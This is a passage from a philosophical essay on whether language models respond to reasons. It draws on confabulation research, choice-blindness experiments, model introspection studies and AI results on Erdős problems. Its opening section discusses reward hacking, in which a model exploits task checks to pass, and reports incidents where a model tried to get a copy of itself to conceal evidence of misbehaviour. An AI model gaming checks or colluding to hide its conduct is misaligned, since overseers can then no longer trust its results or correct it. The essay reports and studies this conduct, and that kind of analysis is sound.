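| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Its report doesn't establish that training that rewards outcomes caused the cheating, though that is a plausible explanation.

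### Wrong reasons or no reasons?

Exploiting a check can require a model to be quite responsive to reasons for belief. To find the expected answer in hidden source code, for example, it has to work out where the code might be and what the code implies. If the code had contained a different answer, the model would presumably have submitted that one. The model is ignoring a reason for action, as it does when it uses metadata that reveals the answer.

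The reward may explain why the model has a habit of cheating without being the model's motivating reason to cheat. Similarly, natural selection favoured squirrels that buried nuts because those squirrels survived the winter, but a squirrel needn't bury a nut with the winter in mind. The model may also have more than a habit, because even training that works like counterconditioning could produce a disposition to respond to reasons, including bad ones.

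An experimenter could find out more by changing the task, with the following predictions.

| Change to the task | Model with a fixed habit | Model that responds only to what will pass | Model that also responds to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit no longer works, and the model can find this out | Tries it anyway | Works on the problem | Works on the problem |
| The exploit works, but the instructions forbid it | Uses it | Uses it | Works on the problem |
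| The exploit works, and the instructions allow it | Uses it | Uses it | May use it |

METR was measuring ability and didn't run this comparison. But the exploits it describes were fitted to particular tasks, which is some evidence that they don't come from a fixed habit. If GPT-5.6 Sol responds to what will pass, it is still responding to reasons, though the wrong ones.

The model may also recognise the right reasons and fail to act on them. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment suggests that a model recognises that someone would object, though it could also be a habit that training inadvertently rewarded. If the model says in a separate conversation that the exploit isn't allowed, but uses it anyway, the failure is probably in reactivity, like the shop model's wrong refunds.

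A model that responds only to what will pass is like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because they are good for trade. It will do honest work as long as that is the only way to pass, and its scores will look the same as those of a model that responds to the rules themselves. Developers can get the model to solve more problems properly by closing each exploit they discover, but they won't know which kind of model they have until it finds an exploit they missed.

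## Do people know their own reasons any better?

People also explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. In a survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

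Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely explains a choice with a reason that didn't produce it. If people often confabulate, a model's false explanation of its answer may be only weak evidence that it doesn't respond to reasons.

### Influences that people don't notice

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They think people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, such as the quality of a pair of stockings rather than its position.

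In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Across eight such word prompts, the average share of students who gave the related answer (here "Tide") doubled from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave the related answer would presumably have given it anyway.

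People also report influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that described the baby's messy crib, and 86% of them said that the description had increased the emotional impact. But students whose version left it out found the passage just as moving.

Split-brain patients provide a more extreme example. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw and a snowy scene so that each picture reached only one half of his brain. His left hand, controlled by the half that received the snowy scene, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The half that controls speech had received only the claw. When they asked him about the shovel, he said that you need one to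 clean out the chicken shed, and he didn't present this as a guess. Because his brain was unusual, the case is poor evidence of how often other people do the same.

### Were the shoppers wrong about their reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises the related objection that the subjects' answers may reflect what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear.

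*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to tell us. This could be true if introspection tells us our motivating reasons rather than mere causes. Suppose a shopper chose the right-most pair because she thought it had a finer knit. Its position may have caused her to think so, but she didn't treat the position as a reason to choose it. Her motivating reason was the finer knit, even though it didn't exist, just as Othello's was an infidelity that never happened. She was right about why she chose that pair and would have been wrong only about why the knit seemed finer.

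This defence works only if the knit seemed finer to her before she chose. If she noticed it only when the interviewer asked for a reason, she was confabulating. We can't tell from the experiment which happened.

Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence that people only guess at their reasons comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. People judged someone's likability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, and said how much various facts had affected each judgment. Observers who had only a general description of the facts guessed how much each one would affect the judgments. The average guesses closely matched the average reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For intelligence, both the reports (0.94) and the guesses (0.98) closely matched the facts' real effects. For the other three judgments, the reports matched the real effects poorly, with correlations between −0.31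 and 0.14. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects that this comparison is confounded, and it does seem too strict. Someone who says she left a party because she was tired may know this directly, even if a friend who saw her yawning could have guessed it. Averages also can't show whether the people most influenced by a fact reported the most influence.

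### When people get their reasons right

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger hits you and walks away, you will know why you dislike him.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Researchers inferred from many decisions how much weight each person gave to each piece of information, then compared this with the weights the person reported. The reports were often seriously wrong, but almost all the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to professionals having learned explicit rules for such decisions, which they can repeat. For the same reason, Nisbett and Wilson expect admissions officers and car mechanics to be reasonably accurate.

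They don't count this as introspection, but people can know their reasons without introspection. If a mechanic has learned that a certain noise indicates a carburettor problem, and she diagnoses cars by listening for it, then the noise is her reason and she can tell the customer so. It doesn't matter whether she knows this by observing her own thoughts or by remembering her training.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

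In the stocking experiment, some people would have chosen the right-most pair whatever its position, so we can't tell which individuals misreported their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

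People noticed only 13% of these swaps immediately. The researchers call the failure to notice *choice blindness*. Some people explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen. Independent raters found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as the follow-up that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had lacked.

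The effect also occurs with moral opinions, for which people may have more reasons than they do for preferring one stranger's face. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements. A strip of paper with lightly glued edges then came away, reversing two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. When explaining their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% clearly argued against their original view at least once. Even when participants had given the most extreme rating, they failed to notice almost a third of the reversals.

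Detection rates vary a lot. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected far more altered answers in an experiment on computers than in one on paper, possibly because they were used to computers malfunctioning but didn't expect a paper form to change. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot replies and then showed them some replies they had rejected as if they had chosen them.

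| What people had chosen or rated | Share of changes they noticed |
|---|---|
| Faces (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% immediately, at most 26% in total |
| Moral principles (Hall and colleagues) | 44% |
| Current moral issues (Hall and colleagues) | 50% |
| Political statements, first experiment (*Depolarizing American voters*) | 12% |
| Political statements, second experiment (*Depolarizing American voters*) | 41% |
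| Chatbot replies (Wu) | 9% |

People sometimes notice something about an altered answer even when they don't object to it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change.

### What a model says mattered most

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested models in much the same way as earlier researchers had tested stockbrokers. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They also named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

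logit P(A) = β₀ + the sum of (β × d) over the four attributes

Here β is the weight of an attribute and d is how many levels better drug A is than drug B on that attribute. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.3 for durability, and β₀ is 0. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, one level worse on durability and equal on adherence. The contributions are 1.5, −2 and −0.3, which add up to −0.8. The model should therefore choose drug B about 69% of the time, mainly because of safety.

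Across four model families, these estimates correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But the models named the attribute with the greatest estimated importance only 61% of the time. In many of the mismatches, the top attributes were close in estimated importance. In the quarter of cases where one attribute most clearly outweighed the others, the model's report disagreed with the estimates only 11% of the time. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging.

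Freedman and Toni examined 314 mismatches by deleting the ratings for one attribute at a time. Deleting the attribute that the estimates had identified changed the choice 59% of the time, and deleting the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. Random sampling could explain some of these changes, but could not easily explain the difference between the two rates. So the models' choices were a better guide than their reports to what had influenced the models, though the attribute they named often mattered too.

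The study also included something like Nisbett and Wilson's observer test. In a new conversation, the same model scored how decisive each attribute was, without first making a choice. The attribute it scored highest was the most important one 61.3% of the time, about as often as when the model reported on a choice it had just made. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the reports are therefore no evidence of introspection. But an observer with the same weights is not independent of the model it observes, so a fairer test would use a different model.

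### Can models tell what they chose or intended?

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly by adding the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. According to Wu, even the best models succeeded only about 20% of the time. Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model tended to call it an accident. But when he had also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and it made up a reason. This suggests that the model judged its intentions partly from its earlier internal states, which is a kind of self-knowledge, even though an experimenter could mislead the model by altering those states.

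Wu tested 15 models for choice blindness. Each model chose between two chatbot replies and explained its choice. The experimenter then calmly thanked the model for preferring the other reply and asked what made that one better. Nine models almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant".

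Most of these models did far better than Wu's human participants, but the comparison is unfair. The models still had their original choice and both replies in the conversation, while the people saw only the reply they had rejected. A fair test would either let people look back at their answers or remove the models' answers from the conversation.

Wu also had the models choose without giving reasons. Four of the 15 then accepted the false claim significantly more often, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that models detect the false claim by shallow text matching. That may be true of those four, but six others almost always objected whether or not they had given reasons. Even DeepSeek-R1 still had its choice in its context, so it may have deferred to the experimenter instead of losing track of what it chose.

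### The parity argument

If people can confabulate and still be rational agents, then a model's unfaithful explanations can't by themselves show that it isn't a rational agent. This *parity argument* is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to deny either that people confabulate or that people who do are rational agents.

Hall and colleagues consider a version of the first reply, that an opinion someone will argue against moments later was never a real opinion. They are reluctant to accept it because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no real views on the country's most prominent moral debates. The reply could still be true, but their results give a better reason to doubt it. People who agreed or disagreed more strongly with a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, so their ratings did reflect something about their views.

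Accepting a reversed answer may be a reasonable response to evidence. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people reason, perhaps unconsciously, that they filled in the form themselves, so the answers must be theirs. A form in your own handwriting is usually better evidence of what you answered than a vague memory. People go wrong when they then invent the considerations that supposedly led to the answer.

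The parity argument removes one objection to the claim that models are rational agents, but it provides no evidence for that claim. We credit the shoppers with responding to reasons because they would presumably have rejected the right-most pair if they had found a hole in it. A model deserves the same credit only if its answers change when the reasons change.

### Are models' false explanations worse?

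The evidence doesn't support the claim that models confabulate much more often than people. Models often fail to mention the hints that influence them, but none of the shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings. These rates depend heavily on the task, and experimenters often choose tasks they expect to produce mistakes. It would be more informative to give people Freedman and Toni's drug problems and see whether they name the most important attribute more than 61% of the time.

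A more promising difference is that the reasons people give can affect what they do later. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, people's altered political preferences persisted for about a week, and the change was greatest in those who had been free to confabulate at length. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) also reported lasting changes. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions, although earlier research in Sweden had.

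So a reason that didn't produce someone's original choice can become a reason for later ones. This isn't obviously a sign of rationality, since the new attitude began with a trick. But it means that people who explain themselves may be committing to a view as well as describing how they reached it.

A model's explanation of a choice usually has no influence outside the conversation, and it is unclear whether the explanation affects the model's later choices within the conversation. To test this, an experimenter could have a model choose a drug and say that safety mattered most, then ask it to choose between a safer drug and a more effective one. If the model chose the safer drug more often than when it hadn't explained its first choice, the stated reason would have had some effect.

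Corrections also usually last longer in people than in models, but people often reject corrections about their own reasons. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people tolerated four times as much electric current if they had taken a fake pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. The researchers thought these people had blamed the pill for symptoms of fear. When the researchers explained this, people typically said it was an interesting theory and probably true of others, but not of themselves.

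People can also forget that they changed their minds. In another study, high-school students who supported busing, the transport of pupils to racially integrate schools, discussed it with a persuasive speaker, and most came to oppose it. When the researchers asked what they had thought before the discussion, the students on average remembered having opposed busing all along.

Models can find out what they would have answered under different conditions, which gives them an advantage over people. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, once they know a user's opinion, can't accurately simulate the decision they would have made without it. But if developers let a model prompt a copy of itself, it can leave out the opinion and see what the copy decides. In the grapefruit example, the model could ask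 several copies which drug is unsafe without telling them that the user suspects B. If the copies usually chose another drug, the model could tell the user that the suggestion had probably influenced its answer, even if it couldn't detect that influence by introspection.

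## Is the rationality the model's own, or that of the people who wrote its training text?

Suppose a tourist in Tokyo has a rash. A doctor writes out a request for the right ointment in Japanese, and the tourist reads it aloud to a pharmacist without understanding a word. His request is sensible, but the doctor did the reasoning. Some philosophers think language models are always in the tourist's position. On their view, a model's answers fit the reasons only because the people who wrote its training text responded to reasons. A system in this position has only *derived rationality*.

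Three arguments support the conclusion that the rationality isn't the model's own, and each needs a different reply. The first is that the credit for a model's good answers belongs to the people who wrote its training text. The second is that a model's evidence is about words, so it can't respond correctly to evidence about the world. The third is that a model isn't committed to its answers, even if they are good.

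### The charge of parasitism

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accuse language models of *epistemic parasitism*, an idea they credit to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human authors connected their words to the world by seeing and handling things, and by giving each other reasons and answering for their claims.
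2. A model has access only to what people have produced. Photographs and sensor readings don't change this, because they are also representations of the world and not contact with it.
3. So when a model's output is right about the world, that is because the authors had already done the work of connecting words to things.

On this view, a model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" has learned that people say this, not that it is true. Floridi and colleagues are mainly concerned with meaning, but they also conclude that a model doesn't understand a low score in training as a reason or consider whether to accept it.

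The purest case of derived rationality is Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead holds intelligent conversations by looking up the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges and giving the reply stored there. It would have a perfect reason rate if the people who wrote its replies had foreseen every variant, but they would have done all the thinking. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't Blockheads, since their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that isn't in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models succeed only on cases that resemble their training examples. The models' trouble with base 9 and altered riddles gives this view some support.

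### Does it matter where a capacity came from?

People also learn to reason from others. A child learns long division by copying her teacher's steps, and at first she may only copy. But if she goes on to divide numbers the teacher never set, and notices when the teacher makes a slip, the ability is her own, even though she got it from the teacher. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Deflating Deflationism* that even human creativity relies heavily on imitating and rearranging earlier work.

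Floridi and colleagues could answer that the child can check her sums against the world, for instance by sharing out sweets. They discuss Guy Dove's view that people's grasp of meaning depends partly on language itself, which lets us think about abstract and distant things. They reply that this presupposes a bodily foundation that models lack. The need for such a foundation is plausible for words like "grasp" and "hot", but it is less clear what a mathematician's body contributes when she proves something about infinite sets. Even if she needed a body to acquire her first concepts, that wouldn't settle whether the reasoning in her proof is her own.

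Grzankowski and colleagues examine the general strategy of explaining away an apparent ability by describing how the system arose or works. They think it succeeds only if the explanation is incompatible with the claim that the system has the ability, and is a better explanation than that claim.

The fact that a model was trained to predict the next token is often compatible with its responding to reasons. A network might learn to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by learning some logic or by memorising the phrase, and the training objective doesn't settle which. Similarly, a description of the neurons that fire when someone adds two numbers doesn't show that she isn't adding.

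Explaining GPT-4's answers by its training to predict tokens also doesn't help us predict which sums it will get right. The explanation applies equally to the sums it got right in base 10 and the ones it got wrong in base 9.

Explanations of this kind sometimes work. People write a great deal about their conscious experiences, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on such text plausibly explains why a model claims to have experiences, without supposing that it has any. A model can write "I feel sad" whether or not it feels anything, but it's hard to see how it could keep getting new sums right without some process that adds the numbers.

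An ability can still seem less impressive once we know what was in the training text. Millière and Buckner note that writing plausible chess moves isn't very impressive if the training data contain thousands of games. To find out what a model can do on its own, we have to look for questions that its training text doesn't answer.

### Where the text runs out

If a model's good answers come only from its authors, it should do badly where no author has settled the matter. Floridi and colleagues say that the borrowing works when the training text contains enough consistent and accurate examples from the subject in question. They count a model's output on a question h as sound if

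P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) is the set of claims a reader would take from the output, and P_human(h) is the set that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable human texts. Air Canada's chatbot made a claim outside the second set when it invented a refund policy that wasn't in the airline's documents.

The test's result for a new theorem depends on how idealised the person is. If she can draw every conclusion that follows logically from the texts, any valid new proof passes, but passing no longer suggests that the model borrowed its answer. If she can draw only the conclusions that people have already drawn, a model that proved something new would fail, which is absurd. The charge of parasitism makes a sensible prediction only if her abilities lie between these extremes. The prediction is then that models can repeat and slightly vary what people have worked out, but can't settle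 questions that people haven't settled.

It is hard to say how new a problem must be to test whether a model's rationality is its own. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a familiar problem with the names changed may not be new enough. The safest choice is a problem that nobody has solved.

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. He picked out 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult for a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. The conditions, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) sets out with the first results, were strict:

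- The model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program checked every step.
- It had one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.
- It had no internet access and no human help, but it could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers.

Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and various set-ups, and it solved three more problems. These attempts don't count towards its score, but the table covers all of Astra's attempts.

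| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The rest | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

These five solutions are hard to credit to earlier authors, because nobody knew a solution to any of the problems as of August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised one. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. A model could guess whether a conjecture is true and be right half the time, but it would still have to supply a proof. Astra also solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts at them.

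The failures are poor evidence for the charge of parasitism, because mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either. Working in Lean is also harder because a model has to prove any known result that Lean's library doesn't include, while human authors can usually just cite it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem outside this test. The written proof was 18 pages long, and a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines.

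A project called First Proof avoided both difficulties by using questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research without publishing the answers, so no model could have read them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that in the project's second round, expert referees assessed ordinary written proofs from four AI systems and gave at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

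### Borrowed methods

Someone who thinks the rationality belongs to the people who wrote the training text can say that models borrow methods instead of answers. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous unsolved problem may need only a small change to existing techniques, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and had straightforward solutions, though he makes exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine likewise reports that one AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

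But accepting this defence means abandoning most of the original charge. Human mathematicians also borrow nearly all their methods, so if borrowing makes a model's rationality derived, the same is true of theirs. Seeing which known result bears on a new question is also a large part of responding to reasons for belief. And not all of a model's skill comes from copying human reasoning, since training with rewards for correct answers greatly improved R1-Zero.

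More of the 68 problems have now been solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 solutions by people or AI as of 29 October 2026, and credits many of them to OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list doesn't show how many of OpenAI's attempts failed or what they cost, so it doesn't give a success rate to compare with Astra's 3%.

How much to trust such a release depends on the form of the proofs. A program can check a proof in Lean, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in discussing ten results that OpenAI announced in August. For the 68 problems, Epoch AI generated the statements automatically and Bloom reviewed them. Any of OpenAI's October manuscripts that lack a Lean proof should count as unverified until mathematicians have checked them.

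The argument against parasitism doesn't depend on those manuscripts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like the one on the unit distance problem as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research. A few clear cases refute the claim that models can't settle questions left open by the people who wrote their training text, though they don't show how often models can do it.

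Mathematics is a favourable case for models, because reasoning from definitions and axioms can be enough to settle a conjecture. Reasoning alone can't reveal whether an unstudied fern is harmless to cats. That limits a model, but it would equally limit a botanist who couldn't leave the library, since both would need someone else to make the observation.

### Evidence about words

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer an "argument from rationality", which Gottlieb and colleagues set out like this:

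1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models don't think.

Here a system is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it arrives at. Stoljar and Zhang hold that thinkers are rational by nature, at least by and large, which leaves room for ordinary human mistakes. They argue that a model could not be rational, because its starting beliefs would always be about patterns of words. Suppose a model's starting belief is that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is", and it infers that Paris is the capital of France. It would be confusing a name with a city, like someone who concludes that the Po is a short river because its name is short.

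Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that a thinking model must be rational, on the ground that bad inferences are still inferences. A maths teacher who finds a faulty inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference at all. Gottlieb and colleagues also return to Buckner's lions. If the sand is slightly too shallow to trap a giraffe, a lioness that attacks has judged badly and may get kicked in the head, but she has still made a judgment. Inferring is a kind of thinking, so an irrational system thinks. (Gottlieb and colleagues don't believe that models are irrational in this sense, since they suspect that models only associate.)

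This objection doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang, who support their premise by imagining a thinker that *never* responds correctly to its evidence and say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker. We can accept that every bad inference is an inference and still doubt that anything could make only bad ones. Chess players sometimes make illegal moves, but someone who made only illegal moves wouldn't be playing chess. However, the imagined case doesn't support the premise as defined, which requires most inferences to be correct. Someone who got 60% of her inferences wrong would still be thinking, though poorly. So Gottlieb and colleagues are right to reject the premise as it stands.

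The premise that a thinking model wouldn't be rational is doubtful too. Patterns of words can be evidence about the world. A historian who has only old letters can infer that a bridge collapsed if people probably wouldn't have written such letters otherwise. A belief also need not be about the signals that produced it. We form beliefs about tables from the patterns of light that reach our eyes. Similarly, the network trained on lists of Othello moves represented the position on the board, which none of the lists described.

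According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang concede that a model's conclusions might also be about words, so its inferences could be correct but only about words. But a model that made mostly correct inferences about words would be rational by Stoljar and Zhang's own definition. They could reply that a rational thinker must respond correctly to evidence about the world. Then it would no longer be obvious that every thinker is rational, because someone could spend her life thinking only about grammar.

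The Erdős proofs also count against the claim that a model can't respond correctly to its evidence. A Lean proof is a string of symbols, and whether it is correct depends only on the symbols and the rules for using them. If Astra has beliefs only about symbols, those are the kind of beliefs it needs to write a proof. The proofs don't show that it would respond correctly to evidence about ferns or refunds. The experiments with altered facts and conflicting documents are more relevant to that question.

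### Standing behind a claim

Keshet is concerned with whether models can be morally responsible, and success in mathematics hardly affects his argument. It has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments and stand behind them is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
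4. Language models have no intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own.

He concludes that they aren't morally responsible, and that responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use them.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so Keshet calls its intentionality *derived*. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. When someone looks into a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought has *intrinsic* intentionality because it is about a dog for her, whether or not anyone interprets it. If there is no dog, she is mistaken.

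A new proof does not contradict this. A seismometer on the seabed may record an earthquake that nobody felt. The reading is new and accurate, but it means something only to seismologists. Keshet accepts that we can judge a model's outputs correct or incorrect. He could therefore grant that Astra's proofs are correct and original, and still say that Astra is no more committed to them than the seismometer is to its reading.

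Keshet's case that models lack intrinsic intentionality is weaker. He argues partly that training captures only statistical regularities in language, so a model's competence must come from recognising patterns rather than grasping meaning. This is the redescription fallacy, the mistake of confusing a network's training objective with what it learned to do. He also says that sampling plays no part in training, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own sampled attempts.

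He adds that even reasoning models select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognising reasons as reasons. In the Erdős test, an outside program did decide which proofs passed, but Astra had to find the proofs.

Keshet combines two separate claims. The first is that reasons don't guide a model's outputs. Experiments can test this claim, and Astra's proofs make it harder to believe. The second is that a model doesn't own its outputs. This could be true even of a model that responded perfectly to reasons, as with Judith's implanted urge.

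Keshet argues that models own nothing they say, because a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another write a justification for breaking them, with no ability to reconcile the two. But a debating coach also argues both sides, so the contradiction alone proves little. How the model responds when someone shows it both texts matters more. An experimenter could run a similar test by telling the model, in the middle of a long project, that its proof of a theorem has a gap, and seeing whether it stops relying on the theorem until it has repaired the proof. In other runs, she would claim a gap that doesn't exist. A model that stopped relying on the theorem only when the gap was real would be treating the theorem as something it had to answer for.

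Even this wouldn't satisfy Keshet, who also requires that the theorem mean something *to* the model. He says that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough to establish that. If so, a model could respond to every reason that a person responds to and still not meet his requirement. That would matter in deciding whether to blame the model for a bad refund decision, but it gives a customer no grounds to expect a bad decision.
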